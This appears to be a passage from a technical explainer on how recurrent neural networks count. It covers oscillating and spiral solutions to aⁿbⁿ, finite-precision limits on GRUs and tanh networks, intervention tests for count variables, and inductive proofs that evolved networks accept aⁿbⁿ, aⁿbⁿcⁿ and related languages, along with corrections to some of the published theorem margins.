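*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language*, a 1995 technical report from the University of California, San Diego, measured the two factors in four trained networks. In networks with more than one hidden unit, these factors are eigenvalues, the amounts of stretching or shrinking along particular directions. The table uses the largest eigenvalue for each symbol.

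| Largest n predicted correctly | Factor for a | Factor for b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

The two networks that generalized have negative factors with a product near 1. The other two have positive factors, so their states drift in one direction instead of oscillating.

*A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, 1999) developed this analysis further, and *Learning the dynamics of embedded clauses* (Bodén and Blair, 2001) restates two conditions from it. First, the shrinking and stretching factors must be inverses of each other. Second, the fixed point for the b's attracts along one direction and repels along another, and the fixed point for the a's must lie on the attracting line. The first b then takes the state almost straight to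 the neighbourhood of the b's fixed point, and the remaining distance along the repelling direction encodes the count.

Bodén and Blair tested these conditions on second-order networks, where the current symbol multiplies the previous state instead of just adding to the input, so each symbol has its own recurrent weights. They trained about 1,200 networks with two state units on n from 1 to 10. Around 150 learned the training range, and about 80% of those oscillated. In a sample of 60 oscillating networks, the factors averaged −0.68 for a and −1.42 for b, and their product averaged 0.96. After further training, the oscillating networks were correct up to n = 18.9 on average and n = 29 at best.

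About 15% of the successful networks used a spiral instead. Each a rotates the state around a fixed point, and each b rotates it back by nearly the same angle while moving it outwards. According to Bodén and Blair, a simple recurrent network can't do this with two units because both symbols share the same recurrent weights and so can't produce rotations in opposite directions. They cite a similar advantage in Bodén and Wiles (2000), where second-order networks learned a context-sensitive language with fewer state units than simple ones.

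The product rule describes the spirals poorly. In 20 of them, the average factors were 0.97 and 1.27, which multiply to about 1.23. If the linear approximation held, this mismatch would compound to a factor of about eight by n = 10, yet these networks were correct at n = 10. The curvature of the sigmoid away from the fixed point must therefore matter, so a proof based only on the behaviour near the fixed point would not cover these networks. The spirals also generalized less far, to n = 12.6 on average and n = 19 at best.

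In Dyck-1 the count can rise again after it has fallen, so an oscillating network must also be able to move back. This adds a condition, which is the second one with the roles of the two fixed points exchanged. Bodén and Blair took 20 networks of each type that had succeeded on aⁿbⁿ and trained them further on Dyck-1. Of these, 6 oscillating and 5 spiral networks got all 20 strings of a first test right. None of 300 networks that started from small random weights learned Dyck-1.

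These solutions are hard to find, and further training can destroy them. After two million training symbols, Wiles and Elman had four networks that were right up to n = 12 and one that reached 18. After three million, none worked beyond n = 11, and many predicted only that the current symbol would repeat. However, small adjustments by hand to the recurrent weights of their best network extended its range to n = 85, so the mechanism could count much further than training had taken it.

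### What finite precision rules out

Siegelmann and Sontag showed that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, if their states are infinitely precise and they have unlimited time after the input ends. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues asked what these networks can compute under conditions closer to actual use. They assume finite precision and one update per symbol, with the answer available as soon as the last symbol is read. The Turing-machine construction packs a stack into a single number by repeatedly dividing by 4, so 32-bit arithmetic runs out of precision after about 15 symbols.

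They compare recurrent networks with the counter machine described earlier, extended to k counters. At any step, the extended machine can also reset a counter, leave it unchanged or compare it with 0. They show that LSTMs and simple networks with ReLU units can do everything this machine does. Simple networks with tanh or sigmoid units can't, and neither can the Gated Recurrent Unit (GRU), a relative of the LSTM without a separate memory.

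The GRU fails because of its update equation:

$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t.$$

The gate z lies between 0 and 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and a proposal $\tilde{h}_t$. The proposal comes from a tanh and lies between −1 and 1, so the state stays in that range too. The LSTM has separate gates for keeping old memory and adding new memory, so it can keep all of the old and add all of the new. An LSTM variant that ties the two gates, with i = 1 − f, cannot do this.

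A simple tanh network also keeps its values between −1 and 1. It can count for a while in the middle of that range, where tanh is nearly a straight line, if each symbol moves the state by a small enough step. Larger counts push the state into the flat part of the curve.

The contrast between the architectures holds if "finite precision" limits how close together two values can be, but not how large a value can get. Only finitely many values then fit between −1 and 1, while the values in an LSTM's memory can keep growing. The oscillating networks are compatible with this result, because they fit more counts between −1 and 1 only by using ever finer differences. If every unit instead has a fixed number of bits, the LSTM also has finitely many states and can't count without limit.

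Could a tanh network at least reach large counts by spreading them over several units in binary, with a positive value for 1 and a negative value for 0? Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network can't do this with three or more bits if the count has to go up on one symbol and down on another. The input to each unit is a contribution from the previous state plus a constant for the current symbol, and tanh preserves its sign. Take the middle bit:

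- From 1 (001), an a leads to 2 (010) and a b leads to 0 (000). The middle bit must be 1 after the a and 0 after the b, so the constant for a has to be larger than the constant for b.
- From 3 (011), an a leads to 4 (100) and a b leads to 2 (010). The middle bit must be 0 after the a and 1 after the b, so the constant for a has to be smaller.

The two can't both be true, even with more units. The proof rules out this particular code but does not rule out other ways of spreading a bounded count over several units.

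Experiments are consistent with this, although they can't establish a limit. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100, and it accepted strings with one b too many from n = 39. In 2019, Suzgun and colleagues trained networks on Dyck-1 and tested them on longer strings. The median accuracy was 100% for LSTMs, 84% for GRUs and 7% for simple tanh networks.

### Finding the counter in a trained network

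In the hand-built LSTM, the weights show which memory entry is the counter and how the output uses it. In a trained network, researchers usually plot the units and look for one that rises with the a's and falls with the b's. Lan and colleagues found such an entry in their best trained LSTM, the one that fails at n = 73. At that length, the entry doesn't reach 73 and dips slightly below 0 near the end. They couldn't tell what the other two memory entries contribute, but these might partly correct the error.

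A unit can follow the count without affecting the output, or it can carry only part of a count spread over many units. Distinguishing these cases requires changing the unit's value and checking whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) ran tests of this kind on a close relative of aⁿbⁿ. The network reads between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols, then a trigger symbol, and must produce the same number of response symbols followed by an end marker. The researchers held four quantities (4, 9, 14 and 17) out of training. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and other networks, and analysed those with accuracy above 99%.

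The test runs the network on two sequences and stops each run partway through. Suppose the first run has five responses left and the second has two. The experimenters take the part of the second run's state that supposedly holds the count, copy it into the first run's state, and let the first run continue. If that part does hold the count, the network will produce two more responses and then the end marker. A trial is correct only if all these symbols are right.

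Their method, Distributed Alignment Search, first learns a rotation of the state space so that a few of the new coordinates encode the count and the others encode everything else. The part they copy therefore doesn't have to be a set of individual units. They trained the rotation on 10,000 swaps and tested it on separate ones.

In the main version of the task, which has three kinds of demonstration symbol, swapping the count this way worked in 99.3% of trials for LSTMs and 94.6% for GRUs. Another possible algorithm keeps separate totals of demonstrations and responses and stops when the two are equal. Swapping either total worked in only about 54% of trials for LSTMs and 42% to 48% for GRUs. This is good evidence that the networks keep one count that goes up and then down.

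In an LSTM with 20 hidden units, two units visibly followed the count, but copying their values gave the right behaviour in only 39.9% of trials. The errors had no regular pattern, such as being off by one. A single learned direction, which is a weighted combination of units, did much better, scoring 82.6% in a 20-unit LSTM. Grant and colleagues conclude that interpreting units from their activity alone can be misleading.

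That comparison may be flawed. For LSTMs, the learned directions cover both the visible state h and the memory c, but the paper describes the single-unit swap as acting on the hidden state vector. If the swap changed only h, it left the additive count in c untouched, and the low score is weak evidence about whether single memory entries act as counters.

A more flexible search can also make the result harder to interpret. In the task where demonstrations and responses used the same symbol, swapping the count in GRUs worked in 37% of trials when the method could use only a rotation, and in 99% when it could use any invertible linear map. But the flexible map also scored 97% to 98% for the algorithm that keeps two totals. A linear map can compute the single count from the two totals by subtraction, so a high score doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Grant and colleagues accept that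 these scores are less informative about the algorithm.

Even where the count was clearly present, swaps in the GRUs examined in more detail produced more errors as the counts got larger and as the two swapped counts got further apart. This may be because small counts are more frequent in training, both for the networks and for the learned rotation. A proof at every length needs more than a direction that carries the count approximately up to 20. It must give the exact update of that direction for each symbol and show that nothing else in the state can disturb it.

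## A proof that one trained network accepts aⁿbⁿ for every n

The network that Lan and colleagues evolved from 500 strings of aⁿbⁿ carries only one number, the count, from each step to the next, so no other stored value can disturb it. Its update rule is short enough to write out in full. The published proof is a table of values and one paragraph of text. Lan and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had provided such a result for a classic neural network before, on these or any other tasks.

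### The network, unit by unit

The network has seven units. Three are inputs and three are outputs, with one of each for #, a and b. The remaining unit, which Lan and colleagues number 6, is the counter. In the table below, [a] is 1 if the current symbol is an a and 0 otherwise, and [b] works the same way.

| Unit | Rule | Resulting values |
|---|---|---|
| Counter (unit 6) | $c_t = \max(0,\; c_{t-1} + 2[a] - 1)$ | Up by 1 for each a, down by 1 for each b |
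| Output for a (unit 4) | $7/3 - 3[b]$ | 7/3 after # or an a, −2/3 after a b |
| Output for b (unit 5) | 1 if $c_t > 0$, otherwise 0 | 1 while some a is unmatched |
| Output for # (unit 3) | $\sigma(-15)$ | Always about 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

These rules are a reconstruction that reproduces every value in the table Lan and colleagues published. The counter's +2 and −1 come from their text. Some of the wiring could differ without changing any value. For example, the output for a could have a bias of −2/3 and a link of +3 from each of # and a. The activation functions fit what Abudy and colleagues report. They started their own searches from this network, and for aⁿbⁿ they added the sigmoid and the unit step to their standard linear, ReLU and tanh units because the network needed them.

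The counter's bias subtracts 1 at every step. An a adds 2, for a net gain of 1, while a b has no input to the counter, so the counter falls by 1. The output for b depends on the counter's value after the update for the current symbol, so it switches off in the same step that the last b brings the counter to 0.

The output rule described earlier turns the three outputs into probabilities by zeroing negative values and rescaling the rest. During the a's, the outputs for a and b are 7/3 and 1, which rescale to the grammar's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. After the first b, the output for a is −2/3, so a gets a probability of exactly 0. While more b's are needed, the output for b is 1 and the output for # is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, so b gets practically all the probability.

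After the last b, the output for b is 0 as well. The output for # has not changed, but it is now the only one above 0, and dividing it by itself gives 1. The hand-built LSTM described earlier also predicts # when nothing else in the network is active.

The network needs the tiny constant σ(−15). Lan and colleagues' output rule gives every symbol the same probability when all the outputs are 0. If the output for # were 0 instead of σ(−15), this would happen after every complete string, and a, b and # would each get a probability of 1/3. The network would then accept abb, because b would have a probability of 1/3 after ab, and # would have the same probability after abb.

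### A run on aaabbb

With n = 3, the units take these values:

| Symbol read | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Output for # | P(a) | P(b) | P(#) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | σ(−15) | ≈ 1 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| a | 1 | 7/3 | 1 | σ(−15) | ≈ 0.7 | ≈ 0.3 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| a | 2 | 7/3 | 1 | σ(−15) | ≈ 0.7 | ≈ 0.3 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| a | 3 | 7/3 | 1 | σ(−15) | ≈ 0.7 | ≈ 0.3 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
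| b | 2 | −2/3 | 1 | σ(−15) | 0 | ≈ 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| b | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | σ(−15) | 0 | ≈ 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | σ(−15) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network predicts one step ahead, so each symbol's probability is in the row above it. The seven symbols a, a, a, b, b, b and # have probabilities of about 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 1, 1 and 1. Their product is 0.147, which is also the grammar's probability for this string, 0.3 × 0.7².

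The three rows for a differ only in the counter, as do the first two rows for b. The outputs depend only on which symbol came last and whether the counter is above 0, so a table with a few rows can cover strings of any length.

### The counter after the opening #

Lan and colleagues list the counter's value after the opening # as 0, which at first seems inconsistent with the update they describe. The counter has a bias of −1 and adds 2 for each a. Since # isn't an a, a plain linear unit starting at 0 would be at −1 after reading it.

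Every later value would also be 1 too low. After aaabb the counter would be at 0 instead of 1, so the network would predict # with one b still missing. With a per-step threshold, it would accept aab, aaabb and so on, and reject every string in aⁿbⁿ.

The network that Lan and colleagues ran can't have behaved like the plain linear version, which would have missed the last b in every test string. Their network made no errors on the predictable symbols of those strings, with n from 23 to 1,023.

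Either of two small changes to the plain linear unit gives the 0 in the published table. The counter can be a ReLU unit, as in the rule above, which turns −1 into 0, or it can have a link of +1 from the # input, which cancels the bias at the first step. ReLU was among the activation functions available to the search, and *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a bracket-counting machine that a single ReLU unit can implement.

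Lan and colleagues define the unit step as 0 at an input of exactly 0. Changing that value to 1 would be a third way to produce the right predictions, because the output for b would then be correct with a counter that is always 1 too low. The counter values in their table would still be wrong.

The code that Lan and colleagues released saves the networks it finds as data files and diagrams, and either would show whether the counter is a ReLU unit or has the extra link. The proof works for either version of the counter, because the two agree after the opening #. From then on the counter never drops below 0 on a legal prefix, so the ReLU has no further effect.

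### The theorem and its proof

Lan and colleagues state in their Theorem 4.1 that, for every string in aⁿbⁿ and at every step, the probability the network gives each symbol differs from the grammar's by less than 10⁻⁶. This is the whole-distribution criterion with a small margin for error.

The argument is a procedure that also works for other networks, provided someone can write out their update rules:

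1. Fix the acceptance criterion.
2. Sort the legal prefixes into a finite number of phases.
3. For each phase, write every unit's value as a formula in n and k.
4. Prove by induction that each legal symbol takes the network from one row of this table to another.
5. Read the probabilities off the table and compare them with the criterion.

The criterion here is a per-step threshold of ε = 0.01. The phases are the four kinds of legal prefix listed earlier, and their formulas make up the trace table.

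| Phase | Counter | Output for a | Output for b | Output for # | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening: # | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | σ(−15) | a |
| During the a's: #aᵏ, k ≥ 1 | k | 7/3 | 1 | σ(−15) | a or b |
| During the b's: #aⁿbᵏ, 1 ≤ k < n | n − k | −2/3 | 1 | σ(−15) | b |
| Complete: #aⁿbⁿ, n ≥ 1 | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | σ(−15) | # |

So far the table is only a claim about the network. If it was filled in by running a few strings and guessing the pattern, the pattern might break at n = 40,000. Induction rules this out by proving an invariant, that after any legal prefix the counter equals the number of a's minus the number of b's. It is enough to check that the invariant holds after the opening # and that every legal symbol preserves it.

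| Before | Symbol | Counter after the update | Phase reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, counter 0 | # | max(0, 0 − 1) = 0 | Opening |
| Opening, counter 0 | a | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | During the a's, k = 1 |
| During the a's, counter k | a | k + 2 − 1 = k + 1 | During the a's, one a more |
| Counter d, with d at least 2 | b | d − 1, which is at least 1 | During the b's |
| Counter 1 | b | 1 − 1 = 0 | Complete |

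The last two rows cover the first b as well as the later ones. If n = 1, the first b completes the string, so the network goes straight from the a's to the last phase.

Every legal prefix is the result of finitely many of these moves, starting from the first row. If the counter is correct before a move, it is still correct afterward, so it is correct for every legal prefix, whatever its length. The other columns then follow from the output rules, which depend only on the last symbol and the sign of the counter. A single test run goes through the same moves, but only up to the length of its string.

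The fifth step is to calculate the probabilities in the four phases. With δ = σ(−15) ≈ 3.06 × 10⁻⁷, they are as follows.

| Phase | P(a) | P(b) | P(#) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | $\frac{7/3}{7/3+\delta}$ | 0 | $\frac{\delta}{7/3+\delta}$ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| During the a's | $\frac{7/3}{10/3+\delta}$ | $\frac{1}{10/3+\delta}$ | $\frac{\delta}{10/3+\delta}$ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| During the b's | 0 | $\frac{1}{1+\delta}$ | $\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}$ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
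| Complete | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

None of these expressions contains n or k, so the errors are the same at every length. Every error is below 10⁻⁶, which proves the theorem.

The proof is this short because the network's only approximate quantity is the sigmoid's value, which feeds the output for #, and that output never feeds back into the counter. The evolved network carries the old count forward with a weight of exactly 1, whereas the hand-built LSTM multiplies it by a sigmoid gate at every step.

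The margin applies to single steps, not to whole strings. In a string with a million a's and a million b's, the tiny errors at each step compound, and the network assigns the string only about two-thirds of its true probability. The absolute difference is negligible because the true probability is extremely small.

The error also appears when we generate strings by sampling one symbol at a time from the network. At nearly every step, the network has a small chance of producing # too early. Over strings of typical length, these chances add up to about one illegal string in 870,000, which is compatible with the theorem.

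### Why the network rejects every other string

Theorem 4.1 covers only strings in the language, but the earlier argument about the first illegal symbol settles whether the network also accepts others. That symbol always follows a legal prefix, so the trace table already gives its probability.

There are four phases and three symbols, which makes twelve combinations. Five are legal and seven are not.

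| Phase | Illegal symbol | Probability | Examples of strings rejected here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | b | 0 | b, ba, bbaa |
| Opening | # | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | the empty string |
| During the a's | # | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ | a, aa, aaa |
| During the b's | a | 0 | aaba, aababb |
| During the b's | # | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | aab, aaabb |
| Complete | a | 0 | aba, abab |
| Complete | b | 0 | abb, aabbb |

Every string of a's and b's outside the language has exactly one first illegal symbol, so it belongs to exactly one row. All seven probabilities are below ε = 0.01, so the network rejects all of these strings. The five legal combinations have probabilities of at least 0.29999997, so it accepts every string in aⁿbⁿ.

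The theorem would have been enough without the table. Every legal prefix is the beginning of some string in the language, so the theorem covers the network's prediction after each one. The true probability of an illegal next symbol is 0, and that of a legal one is at least 0.3. With an error below 10⁻⁶, the network must give less than 0.000001 to any illegal symbol and more than 0.299999 to any legal one. The theorem's bound on legal strings therefore also implies that the network rejects every illegal string, as long as the criterion checks every step.

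Any ε from 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.29999997 gives the same result as 0.01. At exactly 0.3, the network rejects every string, including those in the language, because the constant for # pushes the probability of their first b just below 0.3.

All three non-zero entries are for a premature #. Because of them, the proof doesn't work for a criterion that accepts any probability above 0, even though all the formulas remain true.

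A criterion based only on the last prediction also fails, as it does for the hand-built LSTM. After aababb, the counter is back at 0 and the network predicts # with probability 1, although it assigned probability 0 to the third a.

With this last criterion, it would also matter which version of the counter is the real one. For example, the string abbaab has three a's and three b's, but in the wrong order.

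| Counter | a | b | b | a | a | b | Prediction at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | b |
| Linear unit with a +1 link from # | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | # |

The linear version would accept the string and the ReLU version would reject it. With a per-step threshold, both reject it at the second b.

### What the proof takes for granted

The first premise concerns the weights, because the induction relies on an a adding exactly as much to the counter as a b subtracts. Suppose the ReLU counter's +2 were 1.999. Each a would add 0.999, and after n a's and n − 1 b's the counter would hold 1 − 0.001n instead of 1. This is above 0 for every n up to 999, so the network would be right on all those strings. At n = 1,000, the counter would reach 0 one b too early and the network would predict #.

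If the weight were slightly too large instead, at 2.001, the network would reject even ab, the shortest string in the language. After reading ab, its counter would hold 0.001, which is above 0, so it would predict another b.

The output weights can vary much more without changing which strings the network accepts. With ε = 0.01 and the other weights unchanged, the 7/3 could be any number from about 0.011 to 98, as long as the output for a is still 0 or less after a b. The −15 could be any number below about −4.6. Theorem 4.1 is stronger than acceptance requires. Changing 7/3 to 2 would make the probabilities of a and b about 2/3 and 1/3 during the a's. The theorem would then be false, because its margin is 10⁻⁶, but the network would accept exactly the same strings.

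The second premise is exact arithmetic, because the counter must be able to hold every whole number, which no fixed number of bits allows. Rounding the 7/3 is harmless because that value never enters the counter.

The third is the acceptance criterion, together with the output rule that turns negative values into 0. Replacing that rule with a softmax, without changing the weights, would invalidate the last step of the proof. After a complete string, the outputs for a, b and # are −2/3, 0 and about 0. A softmax would turn these into about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, so the network would accept abb even though its counter was exactly right.

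The proof also assumes that the counter starts at 0 and that # comes before the first letter. Lan and colleagues' task guarantees the opening #.

The proof doesn't depend on how the network was found. A genetic search that rewards short descriptions found it, but the theorem would also hold if someone had designed the same seven units by hand. Lan and colleagues chose the networks in their main results by test score, which would normally make a perfect score less convincing, because a lucky network is more likely to be picked. The proof removes this concern for the aⁿbⁿ network because the induction doesn't rely on test results.

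The proof doesn't cover a second aⁿbⁿ network, which the search found using a smaller training set of 100 strings. That network predicted every predictable symbol correctly for n from 15 to 1,015, so the two networks look the same in an ordinary accuracy table. But its cross-entropy was 0.294 bits per symbol, against an optimum of 0.258, so Theorem 4.1 is false for it.

That score is close to what a network would get by giving a and b probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 during the a's. If this is the only difference, the network trained on the smaller set also accepts exactly aⁿbⁿ. Proving this would require a trace table for that network's weights.

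The same applies to modified versions of the proven network. Gradient descent can't handle the unit step, so for their gradient experiments on aⁿbⁿ, Abudy and colleagues used a different network built only from activation functions that gradient descent can handle. Before any training, its test score was within 0.1% of the optimum. This network may well be correct at every length, but in the proof, the output for b jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the counter is above 0, and a network without that jump needs its own formulas and bounds.

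## Proofs for other languages, and where they stop

Lan and colleagues also state theorems for five other evolved networks, which handle aⁿbⁿcⁿ, aⁿb²ⁿ, aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, Dyck-1 and binary addition. Each proof follows the procedure used for aⁿbⁿ, with a formula for every unit in every phase and an induction over the symbols. Readers can recalculate most of the stated margins from the published unit values. One of the margins is wrong, but its network still distinguishes legal strings from illegal ones.

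### Two counters for three letters

A network for aⁿbⁿcⁿ has to check that the numbers of a's, b's and c's are equal. The evolved network does this with two counters instead of one for each letter. Counter A compares the number of a's with the number of b's, and counter B compares the combined number of a's and b's with the number of c's. If there are as many b's as a's, and twice as many a's and b's combined as c's, all three numbers are equal.

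| Unit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Counter A (unit 8) | Down by 1 for each a, up by 1 for any other symbol |
| Counter B (unit 9) | Up by 2/3 for each c, down by 1/3 for any other symbol |
| Output for a | 1 after #, 7/3 after an a, otherwise 0 |
| Output for b | 1 if A is 0 or less, otherwise 0 |
| Output for c | Always σ(−15), about 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Output for # | B, plus 1 if the current symbol is a c |

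As with aⁿbⁿ, these rules are a reconstruction that reproduces all the published values. With n = 2, they give the following run.

| Symbol read | A | B | Output for a | Output for b | Output for c | Output for # | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | 1 | −1/3 | 1 | 0 | σ(−15) | −1/3 | a |
| a | 0 | −2/3 | 7/3 | 1 | σ(−15) | −2/3 | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
| a | −1 | −1 | 7/3 | 1 | σ(−15) | −1 | a 0.7, b 0.3 |
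| b | 0 | −4/3 | 0 | 1 | σ(−15) | −4/3 | b |
| b | 1 | −5/3 | 0 | 0 | σ(−15) | −5/3 | c |
| c | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | σ(−15) | 0 | c |
| c | 3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 | σ(−15) | 2/3 | # |

Here c is the default prediction, as # is in the aⁿbⁿ network. The output for c never changes, and the network predicts c when no other output is above 0.

Let $n_a$, $n_b$ and $n_c$ be the numbers of a's, b's and c's read so far. After the opening #, the two counters satisfy

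$$A = 1 - n_a + n_b + n_c, \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{3}(2n_c - n_a - n_b - 1).$$

Both equations hold after the opening #, and each letter changes both sides by the same amount, so they hold at every length. During the b's, A is 0 or less until the number of b's reaches n. A then becomes 1 and the output for b switches off. During the c's, $n_a$ and $n_b$ both equal n, so the output for # is $\tfrac{2}{3}(n_c + 1 - n)$, which first exceeds 0 at the last c.

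The network reuses counter A, whose return to 1 marks the end of the b's. Because it has no separate counter for b's, it needs no connection from the b input, and Lan and colleagues point out that this makes its description shorter.

The margin of 10⁻⁶ claimed for this network in Theorem 4.2 holds. The largest error is 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, the probability the network assigns to another c after a complete string. Every legal symbol has a probability of at least 0.29999997. With a per-step threshold of 0.01, the network therefore accepts exactly the strings of the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ, a language that no context-free grammar can generate.

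This proof depends more heavily on exact arithmetic than the one for aⁿbⁿ, whose counter can be off by a thousandth per a and still work up to n = 999. Here, just before the last c, the output for # is exactly 0, and the only other output that affects its probability is the one for c, at 3 × 10⁻⁷. If each c added one billionth too much to counter B, then with n = 5 the output for # would be 4 × 10⁻⁹ after the fourth c. That would give # a probability above 0.01, and the network would accept aaaaabbbbbcccc. A computer running this network already introduces small errors of this kind, because binary arithmetic can't represent thirds exactly.

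The network for aⁿb²ⁿ differs from the aⁿbⁿ network only in that each a adds 2 to the counter instead of 1. On aabbbb the counter is 2, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. After n a's and k b's it holds 2n − k, and the same induction works with this formula in place of n − k. The published proof consists of two short sentences making this argument, without a table of values. If the outputs are the same as in the aⁿbⁿ network, the largest error is again 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, within the 10⁻⁶ claimed in Theorem 4.3.

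### One counter for a sum

The strings of aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ have as many c's as a's and b's combined, as in abbccc. It might seem that the network needs one counter for n and another for m. But each a and each b requires one more c, so it is enough to keep their total. The evolved network has a single counter, which falls by 1/2 for each a or b and rises by 1/2 for each c:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - n_a - n_b + n_c).$$

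The output for # is 7D. It is above 0 after the opening # and again when the c's are complete, and it is 0 or negative in between.

A counter like this can't detect letters in the wrong order. Lan and colleagues give the example of abbaaccccc, which has five a's and b's in total and five c's. The network enforces the order through its outputs instead. The output for a is 0 after any b or c, and the output for b is 0 after # or any c, so abbaaccccc fails at its second a.

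The published outputs give these probabilities, with σ(−4) ≈ 0.018:

| Phase | Output for a | Output for b | Output for c | Output for # | Legal symbols | Most probable illegal symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening # | 961 | 0 | 0.018 | 3.5 | a 0.9964 | # 0.0036 |
| During the a's | 121 | 49 | 0.018 | 0 or less | a 0.712, b 0.288 | c 0.0001 |
| During the b's | 0 | 0.04 | 0.018 | below 0 | b 0.690, c 0.310 | none |
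| During the c's | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 or less | c 1 | none |
| Complete | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 3.5 | # 0.9949 | c 0.0051 |

In Theorem 4.4, Lan and colleagues claim an error below 0.2 in general, and below 10⁻⁴ where the true probability is 0 or 1. The first bound is much looser than necessary, since the largest error is about 0.012. The second bound is false, because the first a should have a probability of 1 but gets 0.9964, and the probability of the final # is off by 0.0051, about 50 times the stated margin. A misprint in the unit values probably doesn't explain this, because the rounded probabilities in the same table, 0.996 and 0.004 for the first step, also contradict the theorem.

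The network still accepts exactly aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ under a suitable threshold. The smallest legal probability is 0.288 and the largest illegal one is 0.0051, so any threshold ε from 0.0052 to 0.288, including the usual 0.01, separates them at every length.

With ε = 0.005, which Lan and colleagues use for their bracket languages, the network also accepts every string with exactly one c too many. The extra c passes because its probability is 0.0051, just above ε. It also raises the output for # to 7, so the final # passes easily. A second extra c would have a probability of 0.0026, so the network would reject it.

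The same values may explain why, as Lan and colleagues mention in a footnote, the network's cross-entropy on the test strings was slightly lower than that of the true probabilities. They suggest that the network may have picked up accidental regularities shared by the training and test sets. But the test set contains only long strings, in which another a follows an a far more often than 70% of the time. Assigning a probability of 71.2% to another a therefore lowers the cross-entropy on these strings. Assigning only 69.0% to another b raises it by almost as much. If the printed 0.04 is exact, the net reduction is around 0.0006 bits per symbol, even without any accidental regularity.

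### Adding binary numbers

For binary addition, the network reads one digit of each number per step, starting with the lowest-order digits, and outputs the probability that the corresponding digit of the sum is 1. Lan and colleagues trained it on all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20 and tested it on 62,500 pairs of larger numbers. It got all of them right, while the best standard recurrent network had 79.4% accuracy.

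At step i, let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the two input digits and $r_{i-1}$ the carry from the previous step. The network has one unit for the total s, one for the new carry r and one for the output digit z:

$$s_i = x_i + y_i + r_{i-1}, \qquad r_i = \lfloor s_i/2 \rfloor, \qquad z_i = s_i - 2r_i.$$

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ stand for rounding down. The carry starts at 0, so the total can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

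| Total | New carry | Output digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

To prove Theorem 4.6, let X and Y be the numbers formed by the first i digits of each input, and Z the number formed by the first i output digits. The invariant is

$$X + Y = Z + 2^i r_i.$$

Before the first step, both sides are 0. The next pair of digits adds $2^i(x_{i+1} + y_{i+1})$ to the left side. On the right, adding this amount to the old carry term gives $2^i s_{i+1}$, which equals $2^i z_{i+1} + 2^{i+1} r_{i+1}$ by the definition of the output digit. So the equation still holds, with one more correct digit in Z. The inputs need at least one extra pair of zeros at the end for the network to output a final carry.

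All the outputs are exactly 0 or 1, so the margin of error is zero. The only state the network keeps between steps is a single carry of 0 or 1, so it doesn't need unbounded memory. This proof would still hold in arithmetic with a fixed number of bits, unlike the proofs for the counting languages.

The task is easier than the version Butoi and colleagues used, in which recurrent networks scored 92%. Their networks read one number after the other and then the proposed sum, so they had to store an entire number of any length. Lan and colleagues say their network extends to more than two numbers by connecting extra inputs to the total. The same invariant covers this case. With three numbers the carry can reach 2, but rounding down and subtracting still give the right digit.

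### Dyck-1 and the depth of nesting

The Dyck-1 network's counter has the value 1 − o, where o is the number of open brackets. The published proof wrongly assigns +1 to an opening bracket and −1 to a closing one, but the values in its table require the opposite signs. The output for # is also 1 − o, the output for an opening bracket is always 1/2, and the output for a closing bracket is ⌊(2 + o)/3⌋.

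In Theorem 4.5, Lan and colleagues claim only that illegal symbols get a probability of exactly 0. This is correct. If no bracket is open, the output for a closing bracket is ⌊2/3⌋ = 0. If any bracket is open, the output for # is 0 or negative, which the output rule turns into a probability of 0.

The printed probabilities for the legal symbols leave out the rounding. The probability given for an opening bracket is 3/(7 + 2o), which follows if the output for a closing bracket is (2 + o)/3 without rounding down. With the rounding, the probability falls once every three brackets.

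| Open brackets | Opening bracket | Closing bracket | # |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 1/7 | 6/7 | 0 |
| 295 to 297 | 1/199 | 198/199 | 0 |
| 298 to 300 | 1/201 | 200/201 | 0 |

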